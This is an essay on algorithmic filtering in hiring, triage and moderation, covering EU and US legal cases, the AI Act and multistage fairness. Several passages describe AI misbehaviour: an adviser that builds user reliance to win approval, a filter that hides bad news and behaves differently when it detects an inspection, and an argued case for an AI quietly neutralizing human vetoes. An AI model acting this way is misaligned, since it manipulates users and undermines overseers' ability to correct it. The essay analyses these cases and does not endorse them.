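Here η is how strongly each message builds reliance, and δ is how fast reliance fades. Suppose a manager who is always free to ignore the advice follows 10% of it at first, with η at 0.05 and δ at 0.01. She follows 44% of it after ten rounds and 72% after thirty, and the share eventually levels off at 83%.

An adviser that is rewarded each time the person approves of its answer may gain by deliberately making the person rely on it, if the relationship lasts long enough. In one of Oberman's examples, the adviser's best strategy includes building reliance when sessions last 16 rounds, but not when they last 15. Wiping the adviser's memory often enough removes the incentive. A limit on ε protects part of what the person could achieve alone, but only if somebody enforces it from outside. Testing the adviser's influence only once, on the day the organization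 starts using it, gives no useful protection.

This theory includes no data on real managers. It also leaves out people who use advice to form a better plan of their own. A ranker with a fixed rule has no strategy for building reliance, although people may come to rely on it because it is usually right.

### Delegating without losing control

A leader can hand over filtering and still control it if she knows the criteria, can easily check the results, has a usable alternative and can reverse mistakes.

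A decision-maker needs to know what kinds of items the filter drops, but not every weight in its formula. The recruiters who misjudged how Fabris and colleagues had sorted their list could not have compensated for the criteria actually used.

Checks have to take little time and effort, or busy people will skip them. A recruiter can easily reread ten rejected applications a week. A child-protection agency will less often review the reports it has closed, although its mistakes are much worse.

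An alternative stays usable only if people keep using it. Danish recruiters could and did search Jobindex's database themselves. If a company dismisses everyone who used to read applications, it may still be allowed to return to manual screening but have nobody who can do it well. Oberman notes that unaided skill fades with disuse, an effect his model does not include.

Reversibility applies both to individual cases and to the arrangement itself. A bank can reopen a complaint and repay a fee, but it can't restore the months a customer went without the money, and nobody can reverse an injury to a child. An organization should therefore delegate less where mistakes are permanent, even if the filter is accurate. The arrangement is reversible if the organization can change vendors without losing its records or stopping work.

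These conditions are separate from accuracy. A manager who checks a mediocre filter and often bypasses it is still in control, while one who can neither inspect nor replace an excellent filter is not, though she may be happier with its results.

### Institutions that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humanity could eventually lose control of the economy, culture and the state by delegating to AI, even if no AI tries to seize control.

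The argument starts with two reasons institutions serve people. People steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and institutions depend on people to run them. A government needs citizens who earn taxable income, officials who apply the law and soldiers who follow orders, and any of them may refuse to cooperate. States funded by oil revenue depend less on their citizens and can more easily ignore them.

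If AI does most of the work that institutions now need people for, institutions lose one reason to look after people. Competition makes it hard for companies to hold back from using AI, because a company that insists on strict human oversight may lose to one that doesn't. Companies can then use their wealth to influence politics and culture, which weakens the remaining limits. Politicians might still pass laws, but rely on AI for advice on which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law is.

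Upstream filtering removes a small part of this human involvement. A clerk who sorts the bank's emails for signs of fraud will also read hundreds of complaints about the dormant-account fee, and she may tell her manager that the fee is cruel, though that isn't her job. If an AI system scores the emails for fraud instead, the manager receives only the scores.

Critics doubt that such losses would add up to the disempowerment of everyone. *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, whose author calls it "very rough", argues that the convincing versions of this scenario either require AI that works against people's aims or end with a few people holding power. Owners of capital would still receive income, and the heads of governments and AI companies would have strong reason to stop a process that threatened them. They are few enough to coordinate, and truthful AI could warn them in time.

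Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the theory includes only feedback loops that make matters worse. People have historically organized, resisted and changed how societies used a technology, so a forecast without serious conflict is implausible.

The reply about leaders holds only if people with formal power keep actual control. Britain's tax office still collects money in the King's name, but he doesn't decide how the government spends it. However, English kings lost their power through a civil war and a revolution, which fits Jedlička's view better than the idea that power slips away unnoticed.

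Institutions may not be a lasting safeguard either. In the model from *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026), institutions protect people only while AI's dependence on humans, plus what AI would lose in a conflict, exceeds the share of resources that people need.

Filtering in organizations today fits one part of the disempowerment argument, since people keep the right to decide while control over the decision moves elsewhere. In hiring, triage and moderation, that control has mostly moved to other people, such as vendors and administrators, and organizations can usually take it back. This is closer to the concentration of power that critics predict than to the disempowerment of humanity.

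The larger argument would matter more if organizations could no longer take back control. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) imagines institutions that treat human judgment as a bottleneck and bypass it until nobody has the expertise to object. This scenario, set around 2049, is speculative, but an organization can check now whether it still employs people who could do the filtering themselves.

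Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems primarily make. That measure could easily miss upstream filtering. If a company's software discards 900 of 1,000 applications and a recruiter approves every hire, the company might report that AI made none of its hiring decisions.

### Error, interest and a filter's own aims

Suppose the bank's executives never hear about the fee complaints. The filter may be inaccurate, because its designers trained it to find fraud and complaints about fees look harmless to it. It may serve its owner, for instance if the vendor earns more when the software closes more tickets. Or it may have aims of its own that nobody gave it, such as keeping the executives' approval by hiding bad news.

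These explanations can overlap. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) argues that software goes wrong because measurable targets capture people's aims badly, not because the software has a will. The paper also argues that a system can serve a company's shareholders well and other people badly. A target of "tickets closed" could be an honest mistake or what the vendor wanted.

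*The Veto Variable* (2026) makes a theoretical case for taking the last possibility seriously. It argues that a single AI system with a correctly specified goal of human welfare could still have reason to leave people's formal authority in place but make it ineffective, because their ability to override the system is an obstacle to any plan. Unlike the process Kulveit and colleagues describe, this one does not require competition between companies.

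The bank could investigate by changing one thing at a time. If better training data bring the fee complaints back, the filter was probably inaccurate. If they return when the vendor's pay no longer depends on closed tickets, the vendor's interest is the more likely cause. If the filter kept hiding them after both changes and passed them on only when it could detect an inspection, that would suggest it had aims of its own. Inaccurate scores and the choices of the people who own or configure the software are enough to explain the field evidence from hiring, public triage and moderation, without assuming that the software has such aims.

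## When the law treats a score or ranking as the decision

The person who signs off on a hire formally makes the decision, no matter who controls the shortlist. This matters in court because many legal rights depend on whether there was a decision and who made it. If software ranks an applicant 400th and nobody reads her application, she may want an explanation or damages from the vendor. The vendor can reply that it only supplied a ranking and the employer decided. Courts and regulators have rejected this kind of reply in some cases and accepted a version of it in others.

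### A credit score that counts as a decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data-protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorizes it and provides safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. When an organization relies on a contract or consent, the person can still ask for a human to intervene and can contest the result.

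The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) has considered whether this rule still applies when an organization buys its scores from a company that makes no decisions itself. Lawyers usually call the case SCHUFA, after the German credit agency involved.

In the CJEU case *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a lender refused OQ a loan after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held about her and told it to erase some data she said was wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its methods, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It said its business partners made the actual decisions.

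The court held that calculating a credit score is itself a decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led a bank to refuse a loan in almost all cases, so the score played a determining role.

The CJEU was also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, OQ could not demand that SCHUFA explain the score, because SCHUFA would not have made a decision. The bank could not explain the score either, because it generally would not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

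The court's test differs from Dahl's measure of power, which compares what happened with what would have happened otherwise. If a careful loan officer would have refused OQ without any score, the score made no difference to the outcome. The score would still count as a decision under the court's test if the bank refused nearly everyone with a low score. That test seems sensible for a right to an explanation, since OQ may need the explanation to find out whether the score was wrong.

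The judgment still allows credit scoring of this kind, but only under one of the three exceptions. The German court had to examine whether German law provided one.

### An unlawful score and a lawful refusal

In October 2023, a service company tried to sign an Austrian man up with the energy supplier Unsere Wasserkraft. Within a minute he received one email welcoming him as a customer and another rejecting him because of his credit rating. The supplier's software had requested a score from the credit agency KSV1870. The man said his score was 403, and a letter from the supplier suggests that the company automatically refused anyone with 400 or more.

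KSV1870 argued, much as SCHUFA had, that it supplied information and had no say in what the supplier did with it. Austria's data-protection regulator, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), found instead that KSV1870 had made an automated decision, because the score was the main reason for the refusal, if not the only one. KSV1870 had no contract with the man and no consent from him, and no law authorized the decision. The regulator therefore banned it from calculating such scores about him for automated decisions unless he consents.

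The supplier had also made an automated decision, but the regulator found this one lawful because it was necessary for a contract. The supplier received at least 6,000 applications a month. At 30 minutes each, checking them by hand would take 3,000 hours, or about 18 full-time employees, which the regulator considered unreasonable. (The supplier did break the law by failing to tell the man about the automated decision.)

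The distinction has a legal basis, since only the supplier was going to have a contract with him. But the argument from volume is generous, because the regulator assumes that staff would check every applicant. If the software refused one applicant in ten and staff checked only those, the work would take 300 hours a month, or about the work of two employees. An employer with 10,000 applicants could also argue that it has no alternative to automatic rejection, which would make the exception easiest to use where software leaves the most applications unread by staff.

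Human review came too late to help the man much. KSV1870 rechecked his score by hand and improved it. The supplier offered him a contract on different terms almost three months after refusing him, but by then he had signed a less favourable one with a competitor. The regulator still found that the supplier had respected his right to human intervention.

noyb (2025), the privacy organization that represented him, reported that the decision was not final and that it expected appeals.

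### The Austrian jobseeker score

Another Austrian case concerned AMAS, a system the public employment service developed to score jobseekers. It used data such as age, sex, education, health and care duties to estimate each person's chance of working a certain number of days within a set period, then sorted people into groups with high, medium or low prospects. The service planned to give most support to the middle group, according to VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm*.

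The regulator banned the system in 2020, before its use became compulsory. A 2023 judgment by Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof, sets out the regulator's reasons. Internal guidelines left the final decision to advisers, but the regulator objected that these guidelines did not bind the service and that nobody could review compliance with them. It also feared that advisers with less time for each jobseeker would routinely adopt the score.

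The Federal Administrative Court overturned the ban in December 2020. It treated the staff's routine adoption of the score as a matter of how the service supervised them, separate from whether the system was lawful. The higher court annulled that ruling three years later, two weeks after the SCHUFA judgment, so the Federal Administrative Court had to decide again.

On 1 September 2025 the court again ruled for the employment service. The trade news site PPC Land reports that it considered human involvement substantive because advisers were "authorized or even obliged to deviate" from the score in each case. An adviser interviewed every jobseeker first. The service trained advisers to look for things the score missed, such as motivation and debt, and the software could not overwrite their corrections. Offices also tracked these corrections so that managers could intervene if an adviser always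 accepted the score.

This describes what advisers were supposed to do. The court found "no indications" that in practice they would treat the score as decisive. PPC Land's detailed account of the ruling gives no figure for how often advisers changed a score during the pilot, which began at the end of 2018. The offices' tracking might have provided that figure, but the employment service had to delete everything connected with AMAS in autumn 2020, according to its head, quoted by VOL.AT. If the tracking records were also deleted, the lack of indications is weak evidence that advisers exercised independent judgment.

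In fairness to the court, the regulator had stopped the system before anyone could observe its compulsory use. A duty to depart from a score is also better than permission alone, because an adviser who is only permitted to depart can lower her risk of blame by following the score instead of her own judgment. But the official manual for Spain's VioGén also described its risk ratings as an aid, and police reportedly accepted about 95% of them.

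The AMAS ruling is compatible with the KSV1870 decision because an adviser interviewed every jobseeker, whereas nobody at the energy supplier looked at the man's application before refusing it. Neither case settles whether a score counts as the decision when a person looks at every file but almost always follows the score. The regulator could still bring an extraordinary appeal in the AMAS case, according to Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025). The employment service has said it will not revive the system whatever happens.

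### What the courts have decided about Workday

American discrimination law covers employers and "any agent" of an employer, so a vendor may be liable if it acts for employers in choosing whom to hire. *Mobley v. Workday* is the main case on whether a maker of hiring software does that.

*Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026) describes Derek Mobley's complaint against Workday. Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, alleges that he applied for more than a hundred jobs with companies that used Workday's screening platform, and that all of them rejected him, often within minutes and frequently before anyone at the employer had opened his file. In February 2023 he sued Workday but none of the employers. No court has yet found that Workday's software discriminated against him or anyone else.

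In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but allowed claims of *disparate impact* to continue. These claims concern practices that look neutral but put a protected group at a disadvantage without adequate justification. At this stage, a judge assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and asks whether they would support a claim. As Mobley described it, Workday's software was "participating in the decisionmaking process" by recommending some candidates and rejecting others, rather than just applying employers' criteria "in a rote way". If that was true, Workday could be the employers' agent.

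A rejection within minutes is good evidence that nobody read the application, but weaker evidence that Workday's AI rejected it. A knockout question written by the employer can reject an applicant just as fast. Under Judge Lin's distinction, such a question looks more like rote use of the employer's own criteria.

In May 2025 the judge preliminarily certified a *collective*, a group of people who can join the lawsuit, for the age-discrimination claim. Fisher Phillips' *Discrimination Lawsuit Over Workday's AI Hiring Tools Can Proceed as Class Action* (2025) explains that this allowed Mobley to notify other applicants aged 40 or over so they could join. Workday had suggested that the collective might include hundreds of millions of people. The judge answered that "allegedly widespread discrimination" was no reason to withhold notice, as People of Color in Tech (2026) reports. Workday said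 the ruling relied on "allegations, not evidence". That is correct, but preliminary certification does not require a finding of discrimination.

The court made several further rulings in 2026.

| Month | What the court decided | What remains undecided |
|---|---|---|
| March | It dismissed part of the latest complaint and let the rest continue | Whether the remaining allegations are true |
| May | Workday need not hand over its customers' applicant data or its own bias tests | What individual employers may have to produce |
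| June | The claims under California law can continue | Whether Workday broke that law |
| July | Workday cannot immediately appeal a ruling that job applicants may bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age law | Whether a higher court will eventually agree with that ruling |

Duane Morris' *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* covers the March order and describes the expanded complaint, which added three named plaintiffs. In *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, Bussing thought other commentators had misread the order and summed up its effect as "not much, carry on". Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* includes the June and July rulings.

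The May ruling may have the largest practical effect. CDF Labor Law's *AI Hiring Litigation* (2026) explains that Workday's contracts make each customer the owner of its applicant data, so the court found that Workday did not control the data and could not be made to produce them. Attorney-client privilege protected Workday's bias tests because its lawyers had selected the data for them and used the results to give legal advice. The evidence about applications that nobody read is therefore spread across the databases of employers that Mobley did not sue. The plaintiffs may have to request it from each employer separately, and more than 11,500 organizations use Workday's software.

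On 10 November 2026 Workday opposed the plaintiffs' request to sue as nationwide classes over race, sex, age and disability discrimination. It also asked the judge to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday called itself a software vendor that "made none of the decisions they challenge". Members of the collective must show that Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened them, and Workday says there is no evidence that it did.

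Workday also says that each customer switches on and configures the three disputed features. One compares a résumé with a job posting, another measures how well an application fits a vacancy, and the third finds past applicants for recruiters. If customers use them very differently, the claims will be harder to try together, but Workday could still have played a part in individual rejections. The hearing on the age collective is due on 9 March 2027 (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*).

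### Taking part in a decision or supplying a tool

Chang defends the theory that Workday can be an agent. The federal statutes do not define "agent", so American courts give the word its common-law meaning of someone who acts on another's behalf and subject to the other's control. Chang argues that the theory therefore does not depend on guidance about AI in hiring that the federal employment regulator withdrew in January 2025.

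Control is difficult to establish because an employer usually cannot see how a vendor's model scores people. Chang replies that the employer needs only a right of control, even if it never uses it. The employer can switch features off, change the settings, audit the results, overrule individual recommendations or end the contract.

This answer is reasonable, but it does not distinguish an agent from a tool, because an employer has the same powers over a spreadsheet. In Judge Lin's example, an employer uses a spreadsheet program to sort workers by date of birth and filter out everyone over forty. The employer would be discriminating, but the program's maker would not be its agent. Workday's software differs because it allegedly supplies the judgment about who should advance.

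Chang therefore looks at how much weight the vendor's output has in the decision:

- A vendor that supplies a database of candidates without scoring or filtering them is providing a tool.
- A vendor whose software rejects people before anyone reads their applications is an agent.
- A vendor that recommends candidates to a recruiter is an agent if the recruiter nearly always follows the recommendations. If she treats them as one consideration among several, it is not.

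The test for recommendations is sensible but hard to apply. As evidence of rubber-stamping, Chang suggests marketing claims about how much screening time a product saves, or statistics showing that recruiters skip everyone below a certain score. But software could save time because it summarizes résumés well, and a recruiter may follow good recommendations after checking them. The statistics are more useful because they show what happened to the people the software ranked low.

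The same product could also be an agent for one employer and a tool for another, depending on how each employer's recruiters behave. This helps Workday's argument that the claims do not belong in one case. Chang points out that the court has defined the collective by what the software does, whichever company built the feature. This definition answers Workday's objection about separate products better than its objection about how customers use them.

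### A match score as a consumer report

Applicants may be able to challenge a score without showing that it determined an outcome. In *Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, filed in California in January 2026, the plaintiffs argue that Eightfold's match scores are reports covered by the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a federal law that lets people see and dispute reports that companies compile about them for lenders and employers. They also rely on a similar state law.

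According to Chang, Eightfold recommends candidates for a recruiter to review and does not reject anyone by itself. Chang thinks this is why the plaintiffs' lawyers chose a different law from the one Mobley used. They may also have preferred a law that does not require proof of discrimination. Under the federal act, a report can qualify if its supplier expects an employer to use it in hiring, even if the employer then gives it little weight.

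If the argument succeeds, applicants could get from the vendor some of the information that OQ wanted from SCHUFA. For example, they could correct a job title the software had misread. But a right to dispute the data would be less useful to someone whose data are correct and whose score is low because the model gives weight to the wrong things. The claim that a match score is a consumer report is still only the plaintiffs' theory.

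### Preparatory tasks in the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on the makers and users of "high-risk" systems, whether or not anyone has complained. Its list of high-risk uses includes filtering job applications and evaluating candidates. But Article 6(3) exempts a listed system if it poses no significant risk of harm, including by not materially influencing the outcome of decisions. A system can qualify if it only performs a preparatory task for an assessment. A maker that relies on the exemption must document its reasons.

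The act limits the exemption by making a listed system high-risk whenever it profiles people. Without that limit, the exemption could cover most of a selection process, because every earlier stage prepares for the final sign-off. Profiling means automated processing that evaluates personal aspects of someone, such as performance at work. A match score does this, so its maker cannot claim the exemption by calling the score preparation. Software that translates résumés or makes them searchable does not evaluate anyone, so it could qualify.

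Some influential steps may still fall outside the high-risk rules. A tool that only writes a rubric does not profile any applicant, so it could plausibly count as preparatory, even though a faulty AI-written rubric distorted one team's ranking of candidates in *Resume-ing Control*. The high-risk list also covers only certain uses, so a system that ranks complaints about a bank's fees is probably not on it, even if the ranking fully determines which complaints the bank's executives hear.

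The high-risk duties do not apply yet. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026).

That amendment did not change Article 22 of the GDPR. In November 2025, the European Commission separately proposed a change to Article 22, but it can take effect only if the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, adopt it. The proposed text would specify when organizations may make automated decisions, instead of giving people a right not to be subject to them. It would also allow an automated decision to count as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it.

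The proposal would strengthen the energy supplier's position in the KSV1870 case, because it would matter less whether 18 employees could have done the checks. It would not obviously undo the SCHUFA judgment, because it does not redefine "decision". A credit agency that has no contract with a person would still need that person's consent or a law authorizing its scoring.

### Two tests in California

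California has two sets of rules that treat human involvement differently. One set, the state's civil-rights regulations, has been in force since October 2025 and applies discrimination law to automated systems that make employment decisions or help people make them. The regulations define an agent to include anyone who acts for an employer "to exercise a function traditionally exercised by the employer", even if software does part of the work. Employers must keep data from these systems for four years.

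The agreement between these regulations, Judge Lin's orders and the plaintiffs' complaint is weaker evidence that the theory is sound than Chang thinks, because the three are not independent. California finalized its regulations after Judge Lin's 2024 order, and the plaintiffs' lawyers had good reason to adopt language she had accepted. But the regulations make the theory easier to use in California, whatever federal courts decide about Workday.

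The state's privacy agency has a narrower test, which covers technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making in important matters such as hiring. An organization can avoid the regulations if a person knows how to interpret the output, considers it along with other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. Businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

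A recruiter who reads every application with a score beside it could therefore fall under the civil-rights rules but not the privacy rules. The privacy rules protect people from decisions made without a real human decision-maker, while the civil-rights rules address discrimination, which can happen even when a person decides carefully.

### One shortlist under three tests

Suppose again that a thousand people apply for ten jobs. A vendor's software ranks them by how well they match the job, the recruiter reads the top 100 applications, and the company hires ten people. It rejects the applicant ranked 400th without anyone reading her application, and the applicant ranked 40th after the recruiter reads his and turns him down.

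| Test | Ranked 400th, unread | Ranked 40th, read |
|---|---|---|
| Did the score have decisive weight? (SCHUFA) | Probably yes | Probably not, unless the recruiter mostly followed the ranking |
| Was there substantive human involvement? (AMAS) | No | Yes, if the recruiter made her own judgment |
| Did the vendor take part in the decision? (*Mobley*) | Probably yes | Probably yes |

SCHUFA dealt with a credit score, not a ranked list, but its reasoning applies well to the 400th applicant. Everyone below position 100 was rejected, so rank and rejection were linked even more closely than low scores and refusals were in SCHUFA. The CJEU treated the score as a decision even though a bank is free to lend to someone with a low score, which weakens any objection from the company that the recruiter was free to scroll further.

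An applicant ranked 400th would have a harder case if the company never rejected her and just left her application marked "active". The CJEU reads "decision" broadly enough to include acts that affect people in many ways, but it has not said whether leaving someone at that rank is such an act.

The result of a test for human involvement depends on which cases a court examines. Suppose software ranks 1,000 applicants, and a recruiter reads only the top 100 applications and rejects 90 of them. If the company counts everyone in the top 100 as recommended, it can truthfully say that she rejected 90% of the people the software recommended. But she departed from the software's advice in only 9% of all cases, and in none of the 900 she never read. Article 22 of the GDPR gives a right to each person, so the lack of any departures among those 900 should matter most to the 400th applicant, but a court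 that asked only for evidence of departures could easily be shown the 90% figure.

Under *Mobley*, whether anyone read the application matters little, because the software scored both applicants. If the software had listed applicants in order of arrival, the vendor would look more like the maker of a spreadsheet. Taking part in a decision is not unlawful in itself, so the applicants would still have to show that the ranking disadvantaged a protected group. But under *Connecticut v. Teal*, the company could not defend a discriminatory stage just by showing that its final hires were balanced.

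The tests also lead to different remedies. If the 400th applicant is a good engineer whom the software misjudged for reasons unrelated to any protected characteristic, American discrimination law gives her no remedy. Article 22 could give her an explanation and a human review, though perhaps from the employer rather than the vendor. SCHUFA and KSV1870 ran their own databases and decided how to use the data, but a hiring vendor that only follows an employer's instructions may not have the same duties. The employer would then have to get the explanation from the vendor.

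She would also need the review before the company filled the jobs. The Austrian energy customer got his after he had signed with another supplier. Timely reviews need not add much work. If one in ten of the 900 applicants whose applications went unread asked for a review, the recruiter would need three more hours at two minutes per application.

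## Auditing every stage of a selection instead of the final approval

Suppose the thousand applicants for ten jobs belong to two groups of 500, A and B. The software's top 100 contains 80 people from A and 20 from B, and the recruiter hires eight from A and two from B.

| | Group A | Group B | B's rate divided by A's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shown to the recruiter, out of 500 | 80 (16%) | 20 (4%) | 0.25 |
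| Hired, out of those shown | 8 (10%) | 2 (10%) | 1.00 |
| Hired, out of 500 | 8 (1.6%) | 2 (0.4%) | 0.25 |

The recruiter hired 10% of the people she saw from each group, so an auditor who checks only her decisions will find nothing wrong. Comparing hires with all applicants reveals the gap, but only the first row points to the ranking as its source. Without that row, the company might respond by sending the recruiter on a bias course.

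The first row is also the strongest evidence, because it covers the most people. Even ten hires from A and none from B would happen about one time in ten if the recruiter picked names at random from her list. An 80 to 20 split between two groups of 500 would almost never happen by chance. That split still doesn't prove the ranking is unfair, since more members of A may have a licence the job requires.

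### An uneven test with a favourable total

The totals can also completely hide an uneven early stage, as they did in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982). Four Black employees of a Connecticut state agency had worked as provisional supervisors for almost two years. To keep the posts, they first had to pass a written test, which they failed.

| | Black candidates | White candidates |
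|---|---|---|
| Took the test | 48 | 259 |
| Passed | 26 (54.2%) | 206 (79.5%) |
| Promoted, out of those who passed | 11 (42%) | 35 (17%) |
| Promoted, out of those who took the test | 22.9% | 13.5% |

The state argued that the process was not discriminatory because its "bottom line" favoured Black candidates. The court rejected this defence five to four. Title VII, the main federal law against job discrimination, protects each employee, and promoting 11 other Black candidates did not help the four who had failed the test. The state could still defend the test by showing that it measured skills a supervisor needs.

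The state made its promotions more than a year after the employees sued and about a month before the trial. If good final totals were a complete defence, an employer could keep a bad test and correct the totals whenever somebody complained.

Justice Lewis Powell's dissent has some force, but the majority's view suits a selection funnel better, because someone rejected at an early stage cannot benefit from more favorable treatment later. A disparate-impact claim relies on a group's results to show harm to an individual, so Powell thought it unfair to let employees use group figures from one stage while forbidding the employer to answer with figures for the whole process. He also feared that employers would drop tests or hire by quota.

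Powell also pointed out that an employer could avoid the ruling by combining the test score with other factors in a single decision, which would leave no separate test to challenge. A match score similarly mixes many criteria and may have no official pass mark. A court might not treat the position in the ranking where a recruiter stops reading as a pass mark.

### Fewer federal checks

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, has long used the *four-fifths rule*. It generally treats a selection rate below 80% of the most successful group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. In *Teal*, Black candidates passed at 68% of the rate for white candidates.

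The EEOC is now withdrawing much of its guidance in this area. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the agency sent the White House a proposal to rescind decades-old guidelines that help employers avoid inadvertent discrimination in hiring. These appear to be the guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule. Colvin's *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the agency voted to rescind its 2012 guidance on screening applicants by criminal history. A question about convictions is a typical knockout rule, so that guidance covered one of the earliest stages of the funnel.

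The EEOC has also voted to propose that employers stop reporting the demographics of their workforces (Law360, *EEOC Takes Key Step Toward Scrapping Workforce Data Reports*). The law firm Littler (2026) counts about 97 EEOC lawsuits on substantive issues in the fiscal year that ended in September, similar to the previous year and part of a longer decline. That count covers every kind of discrimination, so it does not show how many disparate-impact cases the agency still brings.

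These changes do not overturn *Teal*, and federal agencies had already said by 1978 that they would not usually act against one stage of a process if the whole process showed no adverse impact. Applicants can still sue, as Derek Mobley did, but an applicant suing alone will find it harder than an agency would to get an employer's figures for each stage.

### When every stage looks fair

Pass rates multiply from one stage to the next. If a group's pass rate is 80% of another group's at each of three stages, every stage just satisfies the four-fifths rule, but the group's chance of being hired is only 51% of the other's (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8).

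Bower, Strauss and colleagues (2017), in *Fair Pipelines*, prove a version of this for qualified people. Suppose that qualified minority applicants are at least 1 + ε times as likely as qualified majority applicants to get an interview, and at least 1 + δ times as likely to be hired once they have one. Then

P(hired | qualified, minority) ≥ (1 + ε)(1 + δ) × P(hired | qualified, majority)

In one example, a company with 90 majority and ten minority applicants interviews 20 people and hires two. Treating the groups alike gives an average of 0.2 minority hires. Tripling minority applicants' relative chances at either the interview stage or the hiring stage raises the average to 0.5.

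The theorem requires the first stage to be fair to people who are qualified for the job, which is different from being fair to people with good résumés. For example, two groups might each have 100 qualified engineers. In one group 90 have a good résumé, and in the other only 60 do, because nobody taught the rest how to write one. The software passes every good résumé, and the company hires half the engineers who get through from each group. Each stage treats the groups alike by its own standard, but the company hires 45 engineers from one group and 30 from the other.

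A later stage cannot always correct unfairness introduced by an earlier one. Bower and colleagues note that if the first stage passes only one or two minority applicants, hiring all of them may still leave the outcome unfair. In the opening example, the recruiter could hire five people from each group, but only by choosing members of B at four times the rate of members of A. The 480 members of B who did not reach the recruiter would still have no chance of being hired.

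Requiring equal pass rates at every stage can make the final choice worse. *The Price of Local Fairness in Multistage Selection* (Emelianov, Arvanitakis and colleagues, 2019) shows this by comparing the best selection that is fair at every stage with the best one that is fair only at the end, measuring each by the share of selected people who are good.

Suppose an employer interviews 100 of 1,000 applicants and hires 20, ten from each of two equal-sized groups. In each group, one applicant in ten is good, and an interview always reveals who is. The employer can identify every good applicant in the first group from their résumés, but résumés are no help in the second. If the employer must interview 50 people from each group, it will hire about 15 good people, ten from the first group and five from the second. If it only has to hire equal numbers from each group, it can interview ten people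 from the first and 90 from the second, and it will hire about 18 good people.

In tests on three standard datasets, the ratio between the two results reached 1.6 in some cases. Emelianov and colleagues describe this as a 60% loss of precision, but a drop from 1.6 to 1 is 37.5%. Selections that were fair only at the end could also be very unfair at earlier stages. The model assumes that the employer knows exactly how applicants' features relate to their quality, which no real employer does.

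An unequal pass rate is therefore a reason to ask for an explanation, and needing to learn more about one group can be a good explanation. It would not excuse the opening example, where the final totals are unequal too. It might also fail in an American court, because under *Teal* an employer must show that an early test with unequal pass rates is related to the job.

Fair stages can also produce an unfair result in another way. The main example in *Individual Fairness in Pipelines* (Dwork, Ilvento and Jagadeesan, 2020) is a company that chooses people for a team and later promotes the team's best performer. Everyone may have a fair chance of joining, and the manager may compare the members of each team fairly. But if the company always pairs minority employees with a more qualified colleague, whether out of malice or to give them a mentor, the minority employees will rarely be promoted.

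Dwork and colleagues show that such unfairness can be arbitrarily large with only two stages, and that an auditor who checks each stage separately will miss it. The same could happen if software sent small batches of applicants to different hiring managers. An auditor would have to know which applicants each manager saw together, as well as how many people from each group got through.

Auditing only the whole process can also hide a large gap at one stage. Suppose Alice and Bob are about equally good and each has a 10% chance of joining a team. Once on a team, Alice has a 90% chance of promotion and Bob has a 10% chance. Over the whole process, their chances are 9% and 1%, so a gap of 80 percentage points shrinks to eight. The overall figures also don't show which stage the company should change. Dwork and colleagues propose giving similar people similar chances of being placed among each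 kind of competitor, which leaves managers some freedom to change their criteria later.

### Candidates whom no person sees

The same ranker can leave all candidates unseen or none, depending on how an organization uses it. *Transparency as Answerability* (Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang, 2026) studied a municipality considering a recruitment tool that interviews candidates by chat, scores their answers and ranks them without using their CVs. The researchers define a system as transparent to someone if it can answer the questions that person needs to ask for the job they do or the rights they have. They compared three ways to fit the tool into the municipality's hiring.

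| Use of the tool | Who assesses candidates before the next stage | Can a recruiter tell whether a low-ranked candidate met the criteria? |
|---|---|---|
| It only checks fixed requirements | Staff score everyone who meets them | Yes |
| It scores and ranks, and staff then meet to choose | Staff consider everyone, starting from the ranking | Partly |
| It scores, ranks and applies a cutoff | Staff see only those above the cutoff | No |

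In the third arrangement, people still interview, check references and make the final choice, but only among candidates above the cutoff. A recruiter cannot verify that the others were treated consistently and without discrimination, and the hiring manager has no adequate basis for taking responsibility for their treatment. Testing the tool alone would give the same result for all three arrangements.

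The old process was not fully transparent either, because staff chose the shortlist at a meeting without formally recording why. The tool was an improvement in that it left at least a partial record, but outsourced human evaluators scored a minority of candidates, and the recruiter's screen did not show which ones. After the assessment, the municipality began logging its informal decisions, and the supplier had to disclose which candidates people had scored.

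This is one case, and the ratings of which questions were answerable are the researchers' own judgments. Brännström also co-owns the firm that was paid for the municipality's assessment, though the firm received nothing for the research. Anyone with a diagram of the process can check the main finding without relying on those ratings, by looking at whether a path to rejection passes through a person.

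### An audit in five steps

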